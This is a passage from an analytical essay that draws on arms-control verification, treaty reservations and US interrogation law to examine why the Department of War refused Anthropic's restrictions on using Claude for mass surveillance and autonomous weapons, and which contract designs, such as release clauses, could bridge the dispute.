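Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the largest reward the deal can offer for complying, $W$ is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater compared with being caught, and $k$ is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

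Suppose an attempt to build weapons costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success, the weapons are worth 40, and the reward for complying is 10. The attempt has an expected gain of 7, so the chance of detection must be at least 62.5% to deter cheating. If the weapons take longer to build and the chance of success is only 10%, a 22% chance of detection is enough.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on the chance of detection. Suppose the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state. Turning on the other state would be worth 20, plus 0.4 for each percentage point of detection, because more thorough inspections reveal more secrets. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if the chance of detection is at most 75%, so any level between 62.5% and 75% works. If each point reveals secrets worth 0.6 instead, the limit falls to 50%, which is below the 62.5% minimum, so no level works. The two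 states then end up in an arms race or a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

Agreement is possible if either a state can detect enough from outside, using spies or satellites, to do without inspectors, or inspections reveal little beyond whether the other side is complying. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing else, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state would lose nothing by accepting inspections that were certain to catch any cheating.

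The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. For example, Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs to be easier to check than a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors would need to visit a few large plants to check the first, but might have to visit many military bases to check the second.

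### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

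Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. They underestimated how often a state without such weapons would obstruct inspections. Their suspicion was partly justified, though, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This is hard to establish, since some American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

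Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

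The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 included inspections that both sides could accept. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

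The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off probably matters often. Their documents show that officials worried about it, but not that it was the decisive reason in every case. They compare a failed 1964 proposal to freeze nuclear forces with the SALT I agreement of 1972, which succeeded once satellites could count missile launchers. But the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which may have been reason enough to reject it.

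### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, before they had a treaty. They relied on public statements of intention, which the U.S. State Department describes in *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing again. The Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

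In August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. Neither the United States nor Britain had resumed, but France had tested four times since early 1960, and Moscow had warned in May that further French tests might force it to respond. The governments' statements that they would not test had held for nearly three years, but each government had left itself free to resume.

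A treaty was harder, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. So the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960, it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union later withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

In December 1962, Premier Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three visits, thinking he was accepting an American proposal. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side believed he had said two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States later lowered its number to seven, but the Soviet Union rejected that too.

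The difference between three and seven visits could matter a great deal. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose three tremors at random have a 60% chance of visiting at least one test site, compared with 92% if they choose seven. If only one tremor is a secret test, the chances are 15% and 35%. A government might therefore accept three visits if it feared a long series of tests, but would find even seven inadequate if it feared a single important one.

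Khrushchev also worried about what inspectors would see. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, concluded in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles. But Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared more about hiding how weak he was, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Britain had refused inspections for a similar reason 30 years earlier.

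President John F. Kennedy tried to reassure Khrushchev in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963). He accepted reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, and wrote that he would not let the inspections become mixed up with other intelligence-gathering. This was itself a statement of intention that Khrushchev could not check. When the American envoy Averell Harriman repeated the assurance in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev compared it to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

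At the same meeting, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three visits. But he was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought they could detect explosions from outside. They finished the treaty within ten days. In the final bargain, the United States dropped an exception for peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause that let a country withdraw.

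According to ADST (2016), a US organisation that records diplomats' memories, Western governments had long refused a test ban without adequate checks, partly because they thought it would set a bad precedent for later agreements. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by covering only tests they could already detect, but this allowed testing to continue underground. By August, the US government was already preparing for more powerful underground tests.

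A supplier could make a similar compromise by restricting only the uses it can observe. It would then know whether the buyer kept the promise, but it might not be able to observe the uses that worry it most.

### A ban without inspections

With biological weapons, by contrast, states made the promise first and argued about the checks later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

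In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. By July 2001, most states in the talks supported a draft as the basis for a final text. On July 25, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley, 2001). The Arms Control Association reported that he ruled out supporting the draft "even with changes".

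Mahley told reporters that the convention's prohibitions "remain the solemn obligation" of all 143 members, according to the US government's Washington File (2001). The United States was therefore willing to keep a binding promise but not to accept this way of checking it. In 2026, by contrast, the Department of War declined to make the promise itself that Anthropic wanted.

His two objections match the two conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow microbes for weapons, and a small laboratory is easy to hide, so weak inspections would miss a lot. More thorough inspections would have answered this first objection but made the second one worse, because they would go further into drug companies and military laboratories. According to Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, the US government wanted an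 alternative that would not endanger its defences against biological attack, commercial secrets or export controls.

A state hiding a weapons programme could have raised the same objections. Some Americans also thought the protocol was worth having despite its faults. On the congressional panel recorded in Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), former US ambassador James Leonard testified that completing the protocol would improve American security. Even a weak inspection system can deter some cheating, but it can also create false confidence, and the two sides disagreed about which effect would be larger.

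Talks on verification have largely stalled since then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A working group on strengthening the convention was still meeting in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). In September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). If AI could find secret programmes from satellite images and trade records, it might do for biological weapons what satellites did for missile launchers, but if it needed data from inside laboratories, governments would have the same reasons to refuse as in 2001.

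### No first use of nuclear weapons

On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. The United States has declined to make the same pledge. Barack Obama's administration considered one in 2016 and decided against it, and Joe Biden's administration did the same in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Yet the United States says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances. NATO, of which it is a member, calls the circumstances in which the alliance might have to use them "extremely remote".

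The American position is similar in form to the Pentagon's position on Anthropic's restrictions, and option value explains part of it. The 2022 review concluded that a no-first-use policy would carry too much risk because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could cause strategic damage. An administration that saw even a tiny chance of such an attack might highly value the freedom to respond with nuclear weapons.

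But the threat of first use can be valuable even if the United States would never carry it out, as long as its enemies are unsure. Suppose an enemy expects to gain 10 from invading an American ally and to lose 1,000 if the United States responds with nuclear weapons. It will not invade if it thinks the chance of that response is above 1%. A believable pledge could remove this deterrent even if the true chance had always been zero. The condition for signing would need another term for this loss of deterrence, because $qL$ covers only the uses that a party might really want.

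Allies are the other main reason for refusing. Countries such as Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, and some of their officials fear that a pledge would encourage a conventional, chemical or biological attack. If these countries lost confidence in the United States, they might build their own nuclear weapons.

Supporters of a pledge reply that a threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite a nuclear response. They also argue that ambiguity is dangerous in a crisis, because a country that fears an American first strike may fire its weapons early to avoid losing them. A believable pledge, they say, would give that country more reason to wait.

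Opponents often add that no rival would believe a pledge, because nobody can verify it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a pledge would weaken deterrence. In the example, if the pledge lowers the enemy's estimate of the chance of a nuclear response only from 5% to 2%, it still will not invade. The two objections can both be true if allies take the pledge more seriously than enemies do. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, made a similar point when he said that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

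The record partly supports the doubters. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, but Warsaw Pact documents made public after the Cold War included plans to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. The documents do not prove that the pledge was a lie, because military planners prepare for things their governments hope never to do, but they do show why an opponent would have been unwise to rely on it.

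China's pledge has been somewhat easier to believe because China long had a small arsenal and is thought to have kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Both made a surprise attack harder, and other states could partly observe them. China has weakened that evidence in recent years by building hundreds of new missile silos, although a country that only wanted to survive a first strike might build them too.

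Reputation is a weaker safeguard. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which make a forbidden act difficult or impossible. China stored its warheads separately, which was a mild form of this because officers would have needed time to assemble the weapons.

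The deterrence argument does little to explain the Pentagon's refusal. Barring Claude from controlling American weapons would hardly reassure an enemy, since the Pentagon could use another company's model. The Pentagon and Anthropic could also have kept the clause confidential. Deterrence would be a much better reason for the United States to refuse to promise publicly that it will never build autonomous weapons with any technology.

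### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launches

States have discussed such a promise at the United Nations for more than a decade. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva that November.

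The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most countries supported work towards a new treaty. Campaigners blamed Russia most, and said the United States also wanted to keep more freedom to act. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

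In 2019, both countries joined the convention's other members in adopting guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Neither these principles nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 specifies how much control a person must have over an individual attack, so a government can affirm the principles and still build a weapon that chooses its own targets.

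Coe and Vaynman do not discuss autonomous weapons, but their model may help explain why a binding ban would be hard to agree on. A software update could allow a drone that needs a person's approval for each attack to choose its own targets. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the code, and perhaps how troops used the drone, which could reveal how to jam or deceive it. Verification is unlikely to be the only obstacle. Russia and the United States may expect to gain more from these weapons than from a ban, even one they could check perfectly.

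Governments have been more willing to promise that humans will control nuclear launches. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

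The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 wording, which also covers the steps that inform a decision, such as warning a president of an attack. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could tell a president that missiles were on their way and recommend a response, as long as the president made the choice. The statement is also closer to a shared principle than a promise, because "affirmed the need" does not commit either government to anything specific. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections.

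Leaders probably found these statements easy to make because they had little wish to hand their most important decision to a machine. In the model, a deal needs no detection if a party expects to lose more than it gains by trying to cheat. Here the option to automate has little value, so nobody has to open a command centre to foreign inspectors. The statement can still reassure a rival and give officials a reason to object if someone later proposes an automatic system. It would be harder to uphold if faster missiles left so little time to decide that automation began to look attractive.

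If the Department of War has no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, a promise to avoid them should have been almost as easy, unless the department objected to making it to a company.

### How far the comparison holds for software

Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it had the same difficulty detecting a forbidden use as an outside power has detecting underground tests. Prompts that revealed a forbidden use might also reveal targets, sources or plans, so even an honest department would have good reason not to show them to a supplier.

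The forbidden use can also look much like a permitted one. An analyst could search foreign or American phone records with the same model and almost the same query. Counting how often the department used Claude would reveal few secrets, but it would give almost no evidence of whether the department had kept its promise.

Khrushchev feared that inspectors would help the United States target his missiles, but Anthropic was a supplier, not a rival state, and had nothing to gain from an American defeat. Anthropic employees with security clearances, or an independent auditor, could in principle check much more than a foreign inspector. The department would still have to worry about leaks, hackers, and the supplier using what it learned to dispute particular operations.

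A supplier can also respond to cheating by withdrawing its product or refusing to provide the next model. A state that catches a rival cheating may have to choose between tolerating it, starting an arms race and going to war, all of which are harmful. The supplier may lose a contract, but it does not put its survival at risk in the same way. Its threat to respond is therefore easier to believe, which should make a promise possible with less inspection.

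Withdrawal is a limited punishment because it does not stop a copy of the model that the buyer is already running. The threat of withdrawal works best when the buyer has no good substitute, which is also when the buyer has most reason to fear hold-up.

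## Treaty reservations: signing with stated exceptions

A government that dislikes part of a treaty can still join and state in writing which part it does not accept. Lawyers call this statement a *reservation*. The tenant would do something similar if she signed the lease but wrote "except my mother's terrier" beside the no-pets clause.

### How a state excludes part of a treaty

The main rules are in Articles 19 to 23 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 19, a state can make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty rules it out or it is incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". The state must send the reservation in writing to the other states, which normally have twelve months to object. Silence counts as acceptance. The state can withdraw the reservation at any time, but it generally cannot add a new one after joining.

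The rules on reservations used to be stricter. Before the First World War, according to Parisi and Ševčenko's *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention*, a unanimity rule allowed a single objector to keep a reserving state out of the treaty. Between the wars, states in the Americas let a reserving state join, but the treaty applied only between it and the states that accepted its reservation.

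The test of object and purpose comes from the International Court of Justice's *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. The Soviet Union and its allies, among others, wanted to join the Genocide Convention without accepting Article IX, which lets one state take another to the Court. The judges advised, by seven votes to five, that a state could join despite objections if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. They thought the General Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join, but not if that meant sacrificing the convention's aim.

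A state that promised not to commit genocide except against one minority would fail this test. Excluding Article IX leaves the whole promise in place but removes one way for other states to enforce it. The Court has accepted such reservations, and in May 2025 it dismissed Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates because of one. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* explains that some lawyers still question whether Article IX should be optional.

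The test's main weakness is that each state applies it for itself. No court routinely reviews reservations, so two governments can disagree about whether a third has validly joined.

Reciprocity gives states some reason not to make reservations. Under Article 21, if one state excludes a duty, the others no longer owe it that duty either. Suppose two states share a river, and each gains 3 by dumping waste in it and loses 5 when the other does. A state that reserves the right to dump gives its neighbour the same right. If both then dump, the state ends up 2 worse off than if it had accepted the ban.

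Reciprocity does not discourage reservations to human rights treaties. A state that reserves the right to treat its prisoners harshly loses nothing if its neighbour treats its own prisoners harshly too. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos, 2012) found that, in a random sample of international agreements, those on human rights had more reservations than other kinds and were more often imprecise. The lack of reciprocity may be one reason. Use restrictions have the same problem as human rights treaties. If the Department of War keeps the right to use Claude for surveillance, Anthropic gains no matching freedom that the department would mind.

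### The right to retaliate with gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other states joined with two reservations. They accepted the ban only towards other members, and they would stop observing it towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. Between these states, the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use the weapons first.

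An enemy could read the British reservation and know what would release Britain from its promise. The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so it had made no such promise during the Second World War. In June 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the United States would not use these weapons unless its enemies used them first. His policy was almost the same as Britain's, but it was a statement of intention that he or a successor could change. Neither country used gas in battle. Since the promise and the statement had the same result, fear of retaliation probably mattered more than either.

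The governments that joined the Geneva Protocol with this reservation named an event that would free them from their promise. They did not list permitted uses, so the reservation avoids Emil Michael's objection that nobody can predict them all.

An exception that depends on an event is open to abuse when it is hard to verify that the event happened. A government that wanted to use gas could claim that its enemy had used it first. Under the common wording of the reservation, a gas attack also released the victim from the whole Geneva Protocol, including the ban on germ weapons. When the United States finally ratified the Protocol, it reserved the right to retaliate with gas but not with germ weapons.

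The reservation also gave states a reason to keep stockpiles, since they could not retaliate with weapons they did not have. Later treaties banned possession of germ weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The right to retaliate with them was then worth very little, and many governments gave it up. Ireland withdrew its reservation in 1972, Australia in 1986 and France in 1996. Britain gave up the part on germ weapons in 1991 and the rest about a decade later. This is roughly what the theory of option value predicts, though campaigners and changing attitudes to these weapons may also have helped.

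### A promise to obey one's own constitution

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects rights such as life, free expression and a fair trial. The United States ratified it in June 1992 with five reservations, set out in the US government's *Reservations and Declarations*. Article 7 of the Covenant bans torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The United States accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only where three amendments to its Constitution already prohibited such treatment. It also declared that the Covenant's main articles were "not self-executing", so people could not rely on them directly in American courts.

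A reservation that limits a state's promise to what its constitution already forbids can remove more of the promise than it appears to. Suppose an international ban covers 100 kinds of harsh treatment, and the state's constitution already forbids 70 of them. If the state reserves the right to use five named kinds that its constitution allows, it promises to avoid the other 95, including 25 that were legal before. If it promises to avoid only what its constitution forbids, it gives up nothing that was legal. The first reservation looks worse because it names five kinds of cruelty, but it still leaves the state with new restrictions.

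A contract clause that forbids only what the law forbids has the same defect, and a court might read OpenAI's "consistent with applicable laws" wording that way. The Covenant still added something, because the United States had to report regularly to the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors it, and agreed to let other members bring complaints against the United States. The Constitution is also much harder to change than a law or a department's policy, though judges can change how they interpret it.

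Eleven European states objected to the American reservations. Seven of them, including Sweden and the Netherlands, objected to the one on cruel treatment. Portugal complained that limiting a treaty by "general principles of National Law" could cast doubt on a state's commitment. Germany and Italy instead declared that they understood the reservation not to affect American obligations.

Ten of the eleven also stated that their objections did not prevent the Covenant from taking effect between them and the United States. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, the provisions a reservation covers then do not apply between the two states, to the extent of the reservation. This leaves the reserving state in much the same legal position as acceptance would, so the objection's main effect is political.

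All eleven states objected to a more specific reservation, in which the United States reserved the right, subject to its Constitution, to execute people for crimes they committed before the age of 18. The purpose of this reservation was clear because some American states were still carrying out such executions.

In 2005, the US Supreme Court held in *Roper v. Simmons* that the Constitution forbids these executions. After that, the reservation had no practical use unless the Court reversed itself. The UN Human Rights Committee welcomed the ruling in 2006 and again encouraged the United States to withdraw the reservation. In 2014, it was still asking the United States to reconsider its reservations to the Covenant. The delay is probably not evidence of a plan to execute juveniles, since withdrawing a reservation takes political effort and the government had little to gain from it. A party can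 therefore refuse to give up something already illegal mostly out of inertia. The Department of War's refusal is harder to explain that way because it came during active negotiations.

### The committee's criticism and the American reply

By November 1994, 46 of the 127 members of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had made 150 reservations between them, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994). The committee accepted that reservations can help a state join when it has difficulty with a few of the rights. It objected mainly to sweeping reservations that cancel every right that would require a change in national law. It wrote that a state making such a reservation has accepted "no real international rights or obligations". It wanted each reservation to name a particular provision and state precisely what it excluded. It also thought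 that states should not systematically reduce their duties to what their own law already required.

The committee argued that the usual system of objections suits treaties in which states exchange obligations, but not a treaty that gives rights to individuals. Other governments often have no interest in objecting, so their silence is little evidence of whether a reservation is valid. The committee concluded that it had to judge the reservations itself. If it found one invalid, the state would generally remain bound by the Covenant without the benefit of the reservation.

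In its *Observations on General Comment No. 24* (1995), the US government agreed that reservations should be specific and that a state could not lawfully make the whole Covenant subordinate to its national law. But it denied that the committee could make binding rulings. It also argued that one of the Covenant's main purposes was to attract as many members as possible, which called for fairly generous rules on reservations.

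One reply to the committee's complaint about reservations that protect existing law was that most reservations have this motive, and that it can show good faith. A state that means to carry out a treaty will first check its own laws for conflicts, which it need not do if it means to ignore the treaty.

The sharpest disagreement was over what happens to an invalid reservation. The American officials wrote that their reservations were "integral parts" of the country's consent, so the whole ratification might be void if one was ineffective. The UK government (1995) also resisted special rules for human rights treaties, pointing out that the Court had developed the modern law of reservations in a case about one such treaty, the Genocide Convention.

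Both sides had a serious argument. If the committee can strike out a reservation and keep the state in the treaty, it holds the state to a promise that the state expressly refused to make. But if the reservation always survives, or if striking it out also cancels the whole promise, a state can exclude almost anything without much risk. The UN's International Law Commission later proposed a compromise in a non-binding guide, which took its rapporteur nearly 18 years and 16 reports, as Pellet recalls in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. Under the guide, a state that makes an invalid reservation remains a full member unless it has shown that it would not have joined without the reservation. The American reply of 1995 would be good evidence of that.

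A few days after receiving that reply, the UN Human Rights Committee finished its first review of the United States. In its *Concluding Observations of the Human Rights Committee, United States of America* (1995), the committee concluded that the American conditions, taken together, were meant to ensure that the country "has accepted only what is already the law of the United States". It also acknowledged that American law protected many rights effectively, so a promise that adds very little can still come from a government that behaves fairly well.

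The United States has applied the committee's test of clarity to other countries. In June 2011, it objected to Pakistan's reservations to the Covenant, partly because they "obscure the extent" to which Pakistan meant to change its duties. The United States' own exception for juvenile executions had been much clearer, but its exception for cruel treatment was less clear than it looked.

### The McCain amendment

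When it joined the Convention against Torture in 1994, the US government made almost the same reservation about cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It accepted the duty to prevent such treatment "only insofar as" the Constitution prohibited it. Most readers would have taken this as a definition of cruelty.

After September 11, 2001, the CIA held foreign suspects in secret prisons abroad. President George W. Bush's administration reasoned that the relevant parts of the Constitution did not protect foreigners outside the United States, so the treaty's ban on cruel treatment, as limited by the reservation, did not protect them either. Alberto Gonzales, Bush's nominee for attorney general, gave the Senate this interpretation in January 2005. Abraham Sofaer, who had presented the treaty to the Senate as the State Department's legal adviser, objected that the reservation concerned only what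 counted as cruel, not where the ban applied.

Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam, proposed a law to close the gap by banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, "regardless of nationality or physical location". The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 9 in October 2005. The White House had threatened a veto, and Vice President Dick Cheney sought an exemption for the CIA. Bush told reporters "We do not torture" on November 7, while the two sides were still arguing.

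Bush's statement was strictly consistent with his resistance to the amendment, because the amendment also covered cruelty short of torture. But the statement depended on how Justice Department lawyers had defined torture in secret memos that May. They had concluded that waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning, was not torture as the CIA practised it. The agency had used it on three detainees in 2002 and 2003.

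Some people inferred from the administration's resistance that it wanted to keep some harsh methods, and they were right. The case therefore shows that a party's reasons for refusing are not always honest. Some officials argued that the administration needed flexibility for an emergency, but it also had an actual programme to protect. Reporters had already revealed much about the treatment of detainees, whereas in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Dario Amodei said he had no evidence that anyone had reached the company's limits.

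Bush accepted the amendment in December and signed it on the 30th. In a *signing statement*, a president's written comment on a new law, he said the executive branch would interpret the provisions on detainees "in a manner consistent with" his constitutional authority, including his authority as commander in chief. Critics took this as a claim that he could set the ban aside when he thought national security required it.

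The signing statement resembled a reservation but lacked most of a reservation's safeguards. Bush indicated that he was keeping an exception, but he did not identify any treatment he wanted to allow or any event that would justify it, and Congress had no procedure for objecting. The Human Rights Committee had criticised reservations for being this general.

The amendment also defined cruel treatment by the same constitutional standard as the 1994 reservation. It extended the ban to prisoners everywhere but left government lawyers to decide what the ban covered. In July 2007, the Justice Department concluded that the CIA could legally slap detainees and deprive them of sleep for long periods.

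A more specific rule replaced this arrangement. In 2009, President Barack Obama limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's published manual, and Congress enacted a similar limit in 2015. An interrogator can more easily check whether a method is in a manual than whether it "shocks the conscience", one of the constitutional tests that the lawyers had been applying.

### Who makes reservations

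The torture debate makes reservations look like bad faith. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of human rights law, criticised American reservations as "designed to reject any obligation to rise above existing law and practice". If bad faith were the whole explanation, we would expect governments that abuse human rights to make the most reservations.

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, examined six core human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies attach more reservations and similar conditions than other countries. Goldsmith (2005), in *The Unexceptional U.S. Human Rights RUDs*, which also quotes Henkin's criticism, reports that Britain attached 16 reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs) to the Covenant and the United States 12, while North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe attached none. Jack Goldsmith knew this debate firsthand, having recently led the Justice Department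 office that advised on interrogation, where he withdrew an earlier memo on torture.

The pattern has many exceptions. Canada, Spain and South Africa had no reservations in Goldsmith's table either. The counts also involve judgment, because one statement can affect several rights. One broad reservation can also remove more of a treaty than a dozen narrow ones.

Courts may explain much of the difference between countries. *Avoiding Obligation* (Hill, 2016) argues that governments use reservations to avoid duties that would matter, which depends on what their own law already requires and whether their courts would enforce the treaty. A government that controls its judges can promise almost anything with little risk that they will enforce it. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky expected more reservations to provisions that are strong and precise and that require action at home. They tested this on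 ten treaties, one provision at a time, and later research cites their work as evidence that demanding duties attract more reservations.

A government that expects judges to enforce every word of a treaty against it has a reason to read the treaty carefully. This supports the American argument that states that take their treaty duties seriously may make more reservations.

But Neumayer's comparison between kinds of government cannot rule out that a state making a particular reservation wants to do what it has reserved. Suppose 40 of 100 states have independent courts and 24 of those make reservations, compared with 12 of the 60 without such courts. Then two thirds of the states with reservations have independent courts, but only a quarter of the states without reservations do. A reservation would be good evidence that a state has independent courts, but it may also be evidence that the state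 wants to do what it has reserved. When the United States reserved the right to execute juveniles in 1992, it had independent courts and also wanted to carry out such executions.

*Not Fully Committed?* (Helfer, 2006) treats reservations as a way to manage risk. Helfer's later chapter, *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such tools to insurance because they let a state join without knowing how the treaty will turn out. Governments will abuse the tools if they are too easy to use, and others will put less effort into keeping the treaty, but if they are too hard to use, some governments will stay out or break their promises when keeping them becomes more burdensome. The American reservation on cruel treatment required little of the government and protected it from almost any interpretation of Article 7 that went beyond its own law.

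Stating an exception publicly also lets others object to it. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* studied reservations to nine human rights treaties up to 2014. The chance that a state withdrew a reservation rose by roughly one percentage point with each additional objection, though the effect eventually levelled off. The chance was about 12 points higher in years when a UN committee was reviewing the state. These are correlations, and the researchers could not observe private diplomacy, but the findings suggest that objections can influence states even when they have little legal effect.

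### What the other side learns

A government that stays out of a treaty may object to one word or to the whole of it, and outsiders have to guess which. A specific reservation removes most of the guesswork. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, other members knew from its reservations that it would not give up executing juveniles but accepted most of the other articles.

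The Department of War could have accepted a ban on autonomous warfare and reserved the defensive uses that Michael had described. Anthropic would then have known whether the remaining disagreement was about defence or something else. However, a list of reserved weapons might help an enemy if it became public.

A specific reservation would have been even more useful on surveillance. If the department had accepted a ban on mass surveillance "except the purchase of commercial location data", the two sides could have argued about location data. A ban "except as the law permits" would have been easier to sign, but Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from it about what surveillance the department wanted to remain free to do.

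## Contract designs that answer the reasons for refusing

A buyer that refuses a flat ban on X might accept a ban with different terms. Most of the designs below lower one of the costs in the condition for signing, but often by giving the supplier less protection.

### Release clauses

A *release clause* lifts a ban when a stated event occurs or a named person consents, so the party accepting the ban gives up less freedom to act later. In a military contract, the clause should probably require a signed finding that gives reasons, from an official senior enough to answer for the decision, and notice to someone outside the department. The process probably also has to be fast enough for an emergency.

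The deputy secretary's power to waive Directive 3000.09's reviews of autonomous weapons already works somewhat like this. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the department must now tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver in writing, describing the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last. The notice is due within 30 days, so the deputy secretary can act at once and explain later.

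Congress also drafts bans that take longer to lift. Under the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a draft defence law, the defence department could not spend money on cutting American forces in South Korea below 28,500. The ban would lift 60 days after the defence secretary certified that the cut was in the national interest and sent Congress an assessment of its effects. A 60-day wait would be too long for responding to a missile but might be reasonable for starting a new surveillance programme.

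The supplier has to accept that the buyer will sometimes use its product for X. How often depends on who can release the buyer from its promise. The supplier can answer requests too late or ask for too much in return, but a buyer that decides for itself can sign the findings for an exception as a matter of routine. One compromise is to let the buyer decide and have an outsider review the decision afterwards. American foreign-intelligence law does this in emergencies, when the attorney general can approve surveillance before applying to a court but must apply within seven days.

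### Exits with a price

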